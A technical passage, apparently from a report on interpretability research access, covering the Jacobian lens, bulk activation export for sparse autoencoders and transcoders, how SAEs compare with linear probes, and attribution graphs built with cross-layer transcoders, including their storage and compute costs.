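Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee and colleagues, describes a way to list the words that a model is disposed to use, even when it doesn't write them. The method does depend on gradients. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how each entry of one vector changes with each entry of another. For each layer, the team computed the Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to the residual stream at that layer, then averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts. The result J is a matrix with one row and one column for each entry of the residual stream, and the team calls the method the Jacobian lens:

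lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

Setting J to the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, gives the logit lens. Averaging over prompts separates a general tendency to say a word from how it is used in one particular context.

In one test, the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "orange" as the top word at several layers, though the model wrote only the sentence. The J-space is the set of activations that a few of these word directions can add up to. For vectors that represent a concept, the J-space part accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping one concept for another along that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping along the remaining part. The model therefore seems to use the J-space part when it reports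 a thought. The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it covers only concepts that fit in a single token.

Building the lens takes far more computing than using it. Each backward pass starts from one number, and the final vector in the illustrative model has 4,096 numbers, so a full set of matrices takes 4,096 passes per prompt, or about 4.1 million for 1,000 prompts. Each pass covers all layers at once. The matrices take up 34 MB per layer. A researcher interested in only one word, such as "lightning", can start each backward pass from the dot product of that word's row of W_U with the final vector. This gives the word's direction at every layer in 1,000 passes. The interface must allow objectives built from the final residual stream, because an objective based on the logits would also include the final normalisation.

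Once J has been computed, the lens needs the same access as the logit lens: reads at the chosen layers, the final normalisation and W_U. A provider could instead compute J and return the top words for each layer. Swapping one concept for another also requires write access, and the size of the change depends on the current activation, as with clamping an SAE feature.

### Why inference servers don't run backward passes

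A backward pass needs many of the activations that a text server normally discards. In the illustrative model, the neuron activations for a 1,000-token prompt take up 2 GB, on top of the 490 MB for the residual stream. The server can save memory by keeping only the vector that enters each layer and recomputing the layer when the backward pass reaches it, which adds about one more forward pass. The server also can't reuse the KV cache for earlier tokens, so it has to run the whole prompt again.

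Serving software also lacks the code needed to compute gradients. Programs such as vLLM don't record operations for later differentiation, and many of their fast GPU kernels have no backward version. Servers often compress weights to 8 or 4 bits and run them with forward-only kernels. Much of their speed comes from generating tokens for many users together, which a backward pass for one user would interrupt. Providers may also have a security reason to withhold gradients, since attackers can use input gradients to search for text that defeats a model's safeguards.

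These obstacles make gradient access difficult to offer, but not impossible. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built gradient computation into NNsight, along with the ability to modify gradients during the backward pass, which relevance patching and GradDrop require. Researchers can run such experiments remotely on the open-weight models that NDIF hosts. Without gradient access, they can still estimate some derivatives by making small changes to an activation and measuring the result.

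Companies that sell training already run backward passes for customers. For example, Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker in October 2025 as a service for fine-tuning open-weight models. The customer writes the training loop on their own computer. One command sends tokens and a loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The server runs the forward and backward passes, adds up the gradients for a small set of trainable weights called an adapter, and returns the loss and log-probabilities. Another command updates the adapter using the stored gradients.

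For a custom loss, Tinker sends the log-probabilities to the customer's computer, which calculates the derivative of the loss with respect to each one and sends the derivatives back. The server starts its backward pass from these derivatives, as in the gradient interface above, so the customer's code doesn't have to run on the server that holds the weights.

Tinker's backward pass computes gradients at every layer's activations to train the adapter, but Tinker has no hook points for returning them. A customer who downloads the adapter before and after an update can see how its weights changed. However, the server computes that change by multiplying the activation gradients by activations, summing over all tokens and rescaling the result, so it can't replace the gradients in attribution patching. To support the method, a service like this would need to accept a list of hook points, keep the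 activations from one earlier run and return one number per site.

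## Exporting activations in bulk to train sparse dictionaries

Most of the methods covered so far need activations for at most a few thousand texts, but sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders need them for billions of tokens. Researchers train these networks on the activations of a finished model and call both kinds sparse dictionaries, because each contains a long list of directions, a few of which add up to approximate any given activation.

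### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the usual explanation, which is that a model represents more concepts than its activations have entries. Each concept has its own direction, and only a few concepts are present at any one token. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature values f, nearly all of them 0, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation x̂:

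f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The function σ sets small values to 0. In the SAEs that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained at Google DeepMind, each feature has its own learned threshold. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in f)

The squared error penalises poor reconstruction, and the other term penalises having many features active. Older SAEs penalise the sum of the feature values instead, and TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty but keep only the k largest values.

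Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the decoder has directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two, at strengths 3 and 4, reproduce the activation exactly, and so does the third alone, at strength 5. The penalty is 2λ with two features and λ with one, so training favours the single feature.

In the illustrative model, an SAE with 131,072 features has about 1.07 billion weights (2 × 131,072 × 4,096) and takes up 2.1 GB. Training it requires only the model's activations and, as with the tuned lens, no backward pass through the model.

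### Transcoders need both sides of the MLP block

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but its target is different. The input x is the vector that an MLP block takes in, and the target y is the vector that the block puts out:

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in f)

The trained transcoder can then replace the block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used this to trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. With SAEs alone, the effect passes through thousands of neurons and changes with every prompt. With a transcoder, a feature's direct contribution to a later feature is its value times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector, and only the value depends on the prompt. Transcoder features don't seem harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind reading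 of 50 random features of each kind, the team found a clear pattern in 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained transcoders with an extra matrix that connects the input directly to the output, so that no features are needed for the linear part of the block's behaviour. For the two smallest models, they also trained cross-layer transcoders, which need inputs and outputs from every layer at once.

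For any transcoder, the input x and target y have to come from the same token in the same run, so an export has to keep them paired. Exporting the block's output directly is better than calculating y by subtraction, which would add bfloat16 rounding errors to the target and save no space.

### Which tokens, and how many

According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, tens of millions of tokens are enough to train a useful SAE on a small model, but a trillion-parameter model needs billions because it represents more concepts and finer distinctions. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens to train SAEs with about 16,000 features and 16 billion for those with about a million. Much of this data is needed to capture rare features. A feature active on one token in a million occurs 3,000 times in 3 billion tokens, but only 30 times in 30 million.

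Even with plenty of data, SAEs tend to miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some active thousands of times as often as others. Three of the four SAE types they tried found only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all from the most frequent ones. TopK SAEs did best, finding 43%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction didn't mean an SAE had found the right directions.

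Activations also need shuffling before training. Neighbouring tokens come from the same document, so without shuffling, a training step on 4,096 activations could cover only a few topics, and the next step would pull the weights towards different ones. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in groups of about a million activations. They suspect that a perfect shuffle would not have helped much, but did not check. In the illustrative model, a million activations take 8.2 GB, so a server could shuffle each group in memory before sending it.

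Training a sparse dictionary does not label its features. To label one, a researcher finds the texts that activate it most and looks for what they have in common, or asks a language model to do so. Each activation therefore needs a record of its source. Goodfire's pipeline stores the document and the token's position in it, which would add about 24 GB for 3 billion tokens at 8 bytes each.

The corpus also determines what the dictionary covers. The SAEs of Lieberum and colleagues did worst on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because the training text was mostly English. For chat models, McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from public datasets, had the models answer them, and continued training the existing SAEs on the resulting activations. If a provider exported activations only for ordinary web text, researchers would be less able to study chat behaviour.

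Certain token positions can distort the whole dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines the unusually large values that many models produce in a few activation entries at a few positions. In Llama 3.1 8B, these occur mainly at the first token, and including that token raises the share of variance along a single direction from 3% to 97%. Lieberum and colleagues leave out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, but this isn't always enough. In Qwen 2.5 7B, one direction still accounts for 99.7% of the variance without the first token.

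The dominant direction inflates variance explained, the usual measure of an SAE's quality. An SAE on the Qwen model explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction from the activations, train on what remains, and add the direction back to the SAE's output. A researcher can do this after receiving the export, but leaving out particular positions requires a record of which position each vector came from.

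### What 3 billion tokens cost

In the illustrative model, activations for 3 billion tokens at one residual-stream layer take up 3 × 10⁹ × 8,192 bytes, or 24.6 TB. A transcoder needs two vectors per token, or 49 TB. The text itself is about 15 GB. Transferring the 24.6 TB at 1 gigabit per second would take 55 hours.

Goodfire carried out an export of this size on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters. It collected activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer, and after compression they took up about 33 TB, or 11 kB per token. Each node of 8 GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten nodes took about six hours:

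3,000,000,000 / (10 × 14,000) = 21,429 seconds

That is roughly 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, to copy activations out without holding up the computation. Batching and splitting the model across GPUs complicate the copying, since the activations come out in a different arrangement from the input texts.

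The job was also fast because the model did not have to generate text. A server can process existing text in large blocks, but it generates new text one token at a time. If the study concerns the model's own replies, the provider can generate them first and then collect the activations in a separate pass. The ten nodes would have written about 1.5 GB to disk every second, so a provider would need to plan carefully for storage as well as GPUs.

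### Ways to shrink or avoid the export

A researcher can store the activations or stream them, which means training on them as the model produces them. Lieberum and colleagues stored theirs at 32-bit precision, which took about 100 TiB (110 TB) for 8 billion tokens at one place in Gemma 2 9B. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually costs at least ten times less than computing them again. Since researchers typically train several SAEs with different penalties on the same data, storing the activations soon saves money. Streaming is better when disk space is short or when the researcher already knows which settings to use.

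Stored activations also have to be read quickly. Training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B required more than 1 GiB of activations per second to keep the chips busy, so the team set up shared servers that read each batch from disk once and passed it to several training jobs.

**Sending the training code to the data.** The researcher can instead send a training program to the provider's machines and receive only the finished dictionary, which in the illustrative model is 2.1 GB, compared with 24.6 TB of activations. The dictionary should be just as good if the researcher can repeat the training with other settings. But each repeat uses the provider's chips, and faults such as the outliers in Qwen are harder to find without seeing the activations. The provider also takes on the security risk of running outside code.

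This arrangement also allows a type of training that exported activations can't support. McDougall and colleagues finished training some of their SAEs by inserting the SAE's reconstruction into the model's run and penalising the resulting change in next-token probabilities. Like integrated gradients, this requires write and gradient access in the same run.

**Sampling positions.** Keeping one token in ten reduces 24.6 TB to 2.5 TB, but the server still has to process all the text, because each activation depends on the tokens before it. Keeping 3 billion activations at this rate would mean processing 30 billion tokens, which would take 60 hours on Goodfire's ten nodes. The sample would cover ten times as many documents as it would if every token were kept. The positions should be random, because a sample of only early positions would be unrepresentatively easy to reconstruct. Lieberum and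 colleagues found that reconstruction error is close to zero at the start of a text and rises quickly over the first few tokens.

**Reducing precision.** Sixteen-bit numbers take half the space of Gemma Scope's 32-bit numbers, and 8-bit numbers would reduce the export to 12.3 TB. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs in 32-bit but found that running the model and the finished SAEs in bfloat16 made a negligible difference. Eight bits are riskier because of the outliers. If one entry is 1,000 and the others are around 1, a single scale of 256 levels from −1,000 to 1,000 has steps of about 8, so the others all round to 0. Giving each entry of the vector its own scale avoids most of this problem.

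| Option | Data that leaves the provider | Risk to quality | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store 16-bit activations | 24.6 TB once | Little | Every activation, for any later use |
| Stream 16-bit activations | 24.6 TB for each round of training | Little, but changing settings is expensive | The same, if the recipient keeps a copy |
| 8-bit activations | 12.3 TB | Outliers can erase small entries | Nearly the same |
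| One token in ten | 2.5 TB | Fewer examples of rare features | A tenth of the activations |
| Train on the provider's machines | 2.1 GB per dictionary | Fewer repeats and harder debugging | The dictionary's directions |

A researcher who receives raw activations can train any probe or dictionary without telling the provider, and may learn things the provider would want to keep from competitors. If the training happens on the provider's systems instead, the provider can see what the researcher is studying.

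### The scale of published dictionaries

The largest public collections come from Google DeepMind. Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features, though many of the features probably overlap. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 PiB of activations. According to Google DeepMind (2024), the project used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B.

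Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extends sparse dictionary training to every layer of the five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to a million features per SAE at selected layers. The paper reports about 110 PB of stored data and over a trillion dictionary parameters in total, about 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has.

Developers have also trained SAEs on closed models, including Anthropic on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI on GPT-4. An SAE is of little use without activations to feed into it, and Lieberum and colleagues note that it is hard for outsiders to build on dictionaries for proprietary models. They also note that work on larger models usually covers the residual stream at a single layer.

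Smaller projects are feasible too. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on one GPU. The illustrative model's activations for that many tokens would take up 4.1 TB.

A dictionary trained on one version of a model can also work on a fine-tuned version. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to replies from the chat version, and these SAEs disturbed the model's predictions almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat version did. One export may therefore be enough for several fine-tuned versions of the same model.

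### What a reconstruction loses

To measure how much an SAE misses, researchers replace x with the SAE's reconstruction x̂ while the model runs and measure the increase in cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. An increase of 0.1 means that the correct token's probability typically falls by about 10%. The test requires write access and log-probabilities, so a researcher with only exported activations can't do it. It doesn't take much data; Lieberum and colleagues used about 2 million tokens.

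They found that replacing the residual stream with an SAE's reconstruction raises the model's loss more than replacing the output of one attention or MLP block, even when the SAEs leave about the same share of variance unexplained. McDougall and colleagues found the same on Gemma 3. This is probably because a single block usually adds only a small part of the stream. For the same reason, a low loss after replacing one MLP block's output is weak evidence that a dictionary is good. In the three small models that Dunefsky and colleagues tested, replacing an MLP block with its average output raised the loss by about 0.1 or less.

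Some of the damage is avoidable. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with the dominant direction removed, replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions harmed the model up to 44% less than it did with ordinary SAEs of the same sparsity.

They also found that dictionaries differ between training runs. They ranked features by how much the loss rises when the feature is set to 0, and looked for the same features in SAEs trained from other random starting points. In the five models with the worst outliers, on average 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. These unstable features together reconstruct the dominant direction, and each run divides it among them differently. With that direction removed, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features in the affected models recur across runs, but only 44% to 68% of features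 in the whole dictionary do.

### Whether sparse autoencoders beat simple probes

A bulk export is worth requesting only if the dictionary is more useful than a method that needs fewer resources, and the obvious comparison is a linear probe. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using activations from Gemma 2 9B on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe, they picked the features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They hypothesised that features representing recognisable concepts would help most when training data is poor.

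For each task, the researchers chose the best of five ordinary methods on validation data, then repeated the choice with SAE probes added to the list. With plenty of data, the SAE probes won on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average score on test data. They also didn't help on average with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In a direct comparison, they gave no gain when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example because the text was in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

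Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result when they tried to detect harmful requests, including requests hidden by jailbreaks of kinds not in the training data. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and although about 20 features could, they did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE discards information needed for the task.

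Findings from 2026 also raise the question of whether SAE features are a model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. In one version, every decoder direction had to stay within 37 degrees of a random one. These restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on how interpretable their features were (0.87 against 0.90), on probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). A good score on these tests is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's concepts, though the result doesn't mean that trained features are random, since the restricted SAEs still learn something.

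*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that linear probes and SAEs both fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, while sparse coding recovers the underlying variables. Sparse coding also uses a dictionary and needs the same kind of data as an SAE, but it searches for the best few features for each activation instead of computing them in one step with an encoder.

Smith and colleagues gave SAE research lower priority but still found SAEs useful for exploring data. Using SAE features, they quickly saw that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar insights from simpler methods, so even this advantage is in doubt.

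These results suggest that a researcher who already knows which property to detect doesn't need a bulk export. A probe trained on 1,000 labelled examples needs 8 MB of averaged activations, about 3 million times less than the export, and is likely to work at least as well as a dictionary. A dictionary makes more sense when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, and a provider that has already trained one can run it on request. If 100 features are active on a token, returning their indices and values takes about 600 bytes, compared with 8,192 for the activation.

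Tracing a computation through the whole model is a stronger reason to ask for bulk data, because it requires replacing the MLP blocks with transcoders, which a probe can't do. But training a transcoder for each of the 60 layers on 3 billion tokens would take 2.9 PB of activations in total, so an outside researcher would almost certainly have to train on the provider's machines or use transcoders the provider has already trained.

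## Tracing circuits with attribution graphs

A transcoder breaks one MLP block into features, but a model's answer usually depends on many layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic link features from all layers into an attribution graph, which shows the direct linear effects between active features, input tokens and output logits on one prompt. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) made such a graph for Gemma 2 2B on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contains features for Texas between the token "Dallas" and the output "Austin", which suggests that the model identifies the state first.

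The method has five stages, each of which needs different access to the model: training a dictionary that covers all layers, building a substitute model for the prompt, computing the graph's edges, pruning the graph, and testing it by changing features in the real model.

### Training a cross-layer transcoder

The dictionary is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which has a set of features at every layer. A feature reads the residual stream just before the MLP block in its own layer, as in a single-layer transcoder, but it can write to the output of that block and of every later one. Let x(ℓ) be the vector that enters the MLP block in layer ℓ and y(ℓ) the block's output. The CLT computes feature values a(ℓ) and an approximation ŷ(ℓ):

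a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to 0. Training reduces

loss = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i)

The first sum covers all layers and the second covers all features. The vector d_i is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how strongly they are active.

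Features in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) write to many layers because models often add to the same concept layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row with single-layer transcoders, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. In graphs built with 10 million features, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders.

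The team trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and left 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and left 21.7% unexplained.

Each training example for a CLT consists of x and y at every layer for the same token. For 3 billion tokens in the illustrative model, this comes to 2.9 PB, the same as for 60 single-layer transcoders. A researcher can train single-layer transcoders one at a time, exporting 49 TB for one layer and deleting it before requesting the next, but can't do this with a CLT because its layers have to train together.

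*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that stores activations as compressed 8-bit numbers. This reduced storage by a factor of up to 3.6 but introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%. The same reduction would still leave about 0.8 PB to store for the illustrative model.

The CLT itself is also large, because each layer's features need a separate decoder matrix for that layer and every later one. Sixty layers need 60 encoders and 1,830 decoders. With 131,072 features per layer, these matrices take up 2.0 TB, 78 times as much as the model's weights. For Gemma 2 9B, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features on 3 billion tokens would take 3,844 hours on an H100 GPU. Smaller runs are manageable. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100s, using 300 million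 tokens.

### Building the replacement model

Substituting the CLT for the MLP blocks produces a replacement model that computes with features instead of neurons and keeps the original attention blocks. On the 18-layer model, the replacement model built with the largest CLT chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not raise the score. Errors accumulate because each layer receives inputs altered by errors in earlier layers. Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a small Qwen model with single-layer transcoders, on prompts about how AI agents use memory.

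To explain one particular answer, a replacement model that is wrong half the time isn't good enough. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, with three adjustments:

1. It uses the attention patterns from the original model's run on that prompt as fixed numbers.
2. It also fixes the normalisation denominators, the sizes by which the model divides its vectors.
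3. At every layer and token, it adds the error, y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ), as a constant.

The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. Its only remaining nonlinearities are the feature thresholds, so the direct effect of one feature on another can be computed by multiplication. The errors appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation.

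This stage requires the inputs and outputs of all the MLP blocks, which take up 49 MB for a 50-token prompt in the illustrative model. The attention patterns for all 3,840 heads take up only 19 MB for the same prompt, but a server with a fused attention kernel doesn't store them.

### Computing the edges

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ) · e_t, summed over the layers ℓ that s writes to before t reads

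Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s(ℓ) is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. J(ℓ) is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's token and layer ℓ affects the target. It includes all paths through attention heads and residual connections but excludes paths through other MLP blocks, because features account for those.

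Suppose a source feature has an activation of 3 and decoder vectors (1, 0) for layer 10 and (0, 2) for layer 11. The target feature reads at the same token in layer 12, with encoder vector (0.5, 0.25). If we ignore normalisation and no attention head carries the source's output to the target, J leaves the decoder vectors unchanged, and the edge weight is 3 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 3. If the target is at a later token, the source can affect it only through attention heads, so J multiplies the source's decoder vectors by the heads' weight matrices and their fixed attention weights.

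The edges into a feature, including those from errors and token embeddings, add up to the feature's value before the threshold, apart from any constant in the encoder. Each edge is therefore an exact contribution to that value in the local replacement model. In attribution patching, the gradient only approximates the effect of a patch.

One backward pass gives all the edges into one target. The server starts the pass from the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads its input, or from the token's row in the unembedding matrix if the target is a logit. It applies stop-gradients so that the pass treats the attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs as constants. The pass produces a vector at each earlier layer and token, and the server takes dot products of these vectors with the decoder vectors to get the edges. For an edge from an input token, it uses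 the token's embedding in place of a decoder vector. An interface that returns only ordinary gradients can't support this, because its gradients would also pass through the attention scores and the MLP blocks.

Hanna and colleagues wrote circuit-tracer, an open-source library that carries out these steps. It starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they already make up 95% of the probability. They tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source work. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that a graph took a few seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one, with a limit of 7,500 feature nodes. A later release of circuit-tracer lists a CLT for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and single-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

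### Pruning

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so researchers keep only the parts that influence the output most. To measure influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

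where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the logit for "Austin" receives 3 from a Texas feature and −1 from an error node. Their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If the Texas feature receives 2 from the token "Dallas" and 2 from another error node, "Dallas" has an influence of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 on the logit.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%, and cuts the number of edges by a factor of about 500. On one prompt about an acronym, the default left 55 nodes. Pruning uses only the table of edges, so it needs no access to the model.

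The same calculation gives a replacement score, the share of influence that runs from the input tokens to the output entirely through features. In the "Austin" example it is 0.375, even though features supply three quarters of the logit's direct input. A completeness score gives partial credit for nodes whose immediate inputs are mostly features. These scores can be compared only between dictionaries with similar numbers of active features. In a comparison of four dictionary designs, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) found that the design with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, because it used 452 features per token while others used 360.

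### Testing a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which may work differently from the original. To check the graph, researchers change a feature's contribution in the original model and see whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

A CLT feature writes to many layers, which makes this harder than ordinary steering. If the feature's write to layer 2 already causes part of what the model does in layer 3, adding its vectors in both layers counts that part twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. To multiply a feature's activation a by M, they calculate new MLP outputs in advance for a range of layers:

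y′(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (M − 1) · a · d(ℓ)

They fix the MLP outputs in that range at these values, keep the original attention patterns, and let the model compute the later layers as usual. The interface must therefore support overwriting MLP outputs at several layers in one run and reusing stored attention patterns.

Hanna and colleagues tested the Dallas graph in a similar way, over layers 16 to 21. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to 10 times the values they had on a prompt about Oakland. The most likely answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which had a probability of 0.303.

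On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that works out the last digit from 6 and 9 and others that estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, which fits separate paths for size and last digit. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, where 6 + 6 would predict 92, and the team warns against reading too much into the exact digits.

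Some of this agreement is automatic. With attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next one must match the graph, because both come from the same linear calculation. The more informative test is whether the effect continues to later features and to the output. Across 20 prompts, the influence between pairs of features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature of each pair. For larger changes, the local replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer later but increasingly diverged after that. In the published case studies, the team also chose, for each group of features, the range of layers with the strongest effect on the output. These experiments show that a group of features can change the answer, but they probably overstate its usual effect.

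### Returning graphs without the weights

An outside researcher can study a graph without a copy of the weights, because a server can do every calculation that involves them. The amount of data sent depends heavily on what the server returns. Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens with 100 active features each, which gives 5,000 targets. Each backward pass produces an 8,192-byte vector for each of 60 layers and 50 tokens, or about 25 MB. Returning these raw vectors for all 5,000 targets takes about 120 GB. If the server does the dot products and returns only the edge weights, the 5,000 × 5,000 = 25 million edges take 100 MB at 4 bytes each. Edges from the error nodes and input tokens add about 60 MB. Pruning on the server would reduce the total to about 1 MB.

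| Stage | Operations needed | Data in the illustrative model |
|---|---|---|
| Train the CLT | Bulk export of MLP inputs and outputs at all layers | 2.9 PB for 3 billion tokens |
| Build the local replacement model | Reads of MLP inputs and outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators | About 70 MB for 50 tokens |
| Compute the edges | Backward passes with stop-gradients from chosen vectors, embeddings and unembedding rows | 120 GB as vectors, or 100 MB as edge weights |
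| Prune | None | None |
| Validate | Writes to MLP outputs at several layers with fixed attention patterns, and logits | A feature's number and its new value, if the server holds the CLT |

The number of edges grows with the square of the prompt's length. A 1,000-token prompt with 100,000 active features would have 10 billion edges, which would take up 40 GB. A server can instead build the graph in order of importance, as Ameisen and colleagues do for long prompts. The server starts from the logits, finds the features that influence them most, computes the edges into those features, and continues until it reaches a limit. This loop should run on the server because otherwise each round would need a new request.

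The provider would have to supply labels or example texts for the features, because users can't interpret feature numbers alone. It would also have to decide whether users can upload their own encoder and decoder vectors. As with uploaded probes, users could upload vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere and read off hidden values, in this case the entries of the Jacobian, which depend directly on the attention weights. The provider can avoid this problem by using a dictionary that it keeps private.

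Some researchers already use attribution graphs with open-weight models. According to Hanna and colleagues, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, makes graphs on request for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B and lets users change features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to group and label features, starting from finished graphs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a way to use the graph's structure at each step of a model's written reasoning to predict whether that step is wrong.

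A service that returns only active features would leave out some explanations. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people and things suppress features for being unable to answer. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but inactive features aren't in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". The service should therefore let users name inactive features as additional targets.

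### What the graphs leave out about attention

Because the graph takes the attention patterns as given, it can't explain why a head attended to a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that a head attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it, which is the main part of the mechanism. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the answer "B" came from the token after "(B)", but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The team calls its graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

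A head's attention score is a product of a query and a key, so explaining the score means dividing it among pairs of features, one at each token. If 100 features are active at each token, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of tokens. Researchers have tried to reduce this number in two ways.

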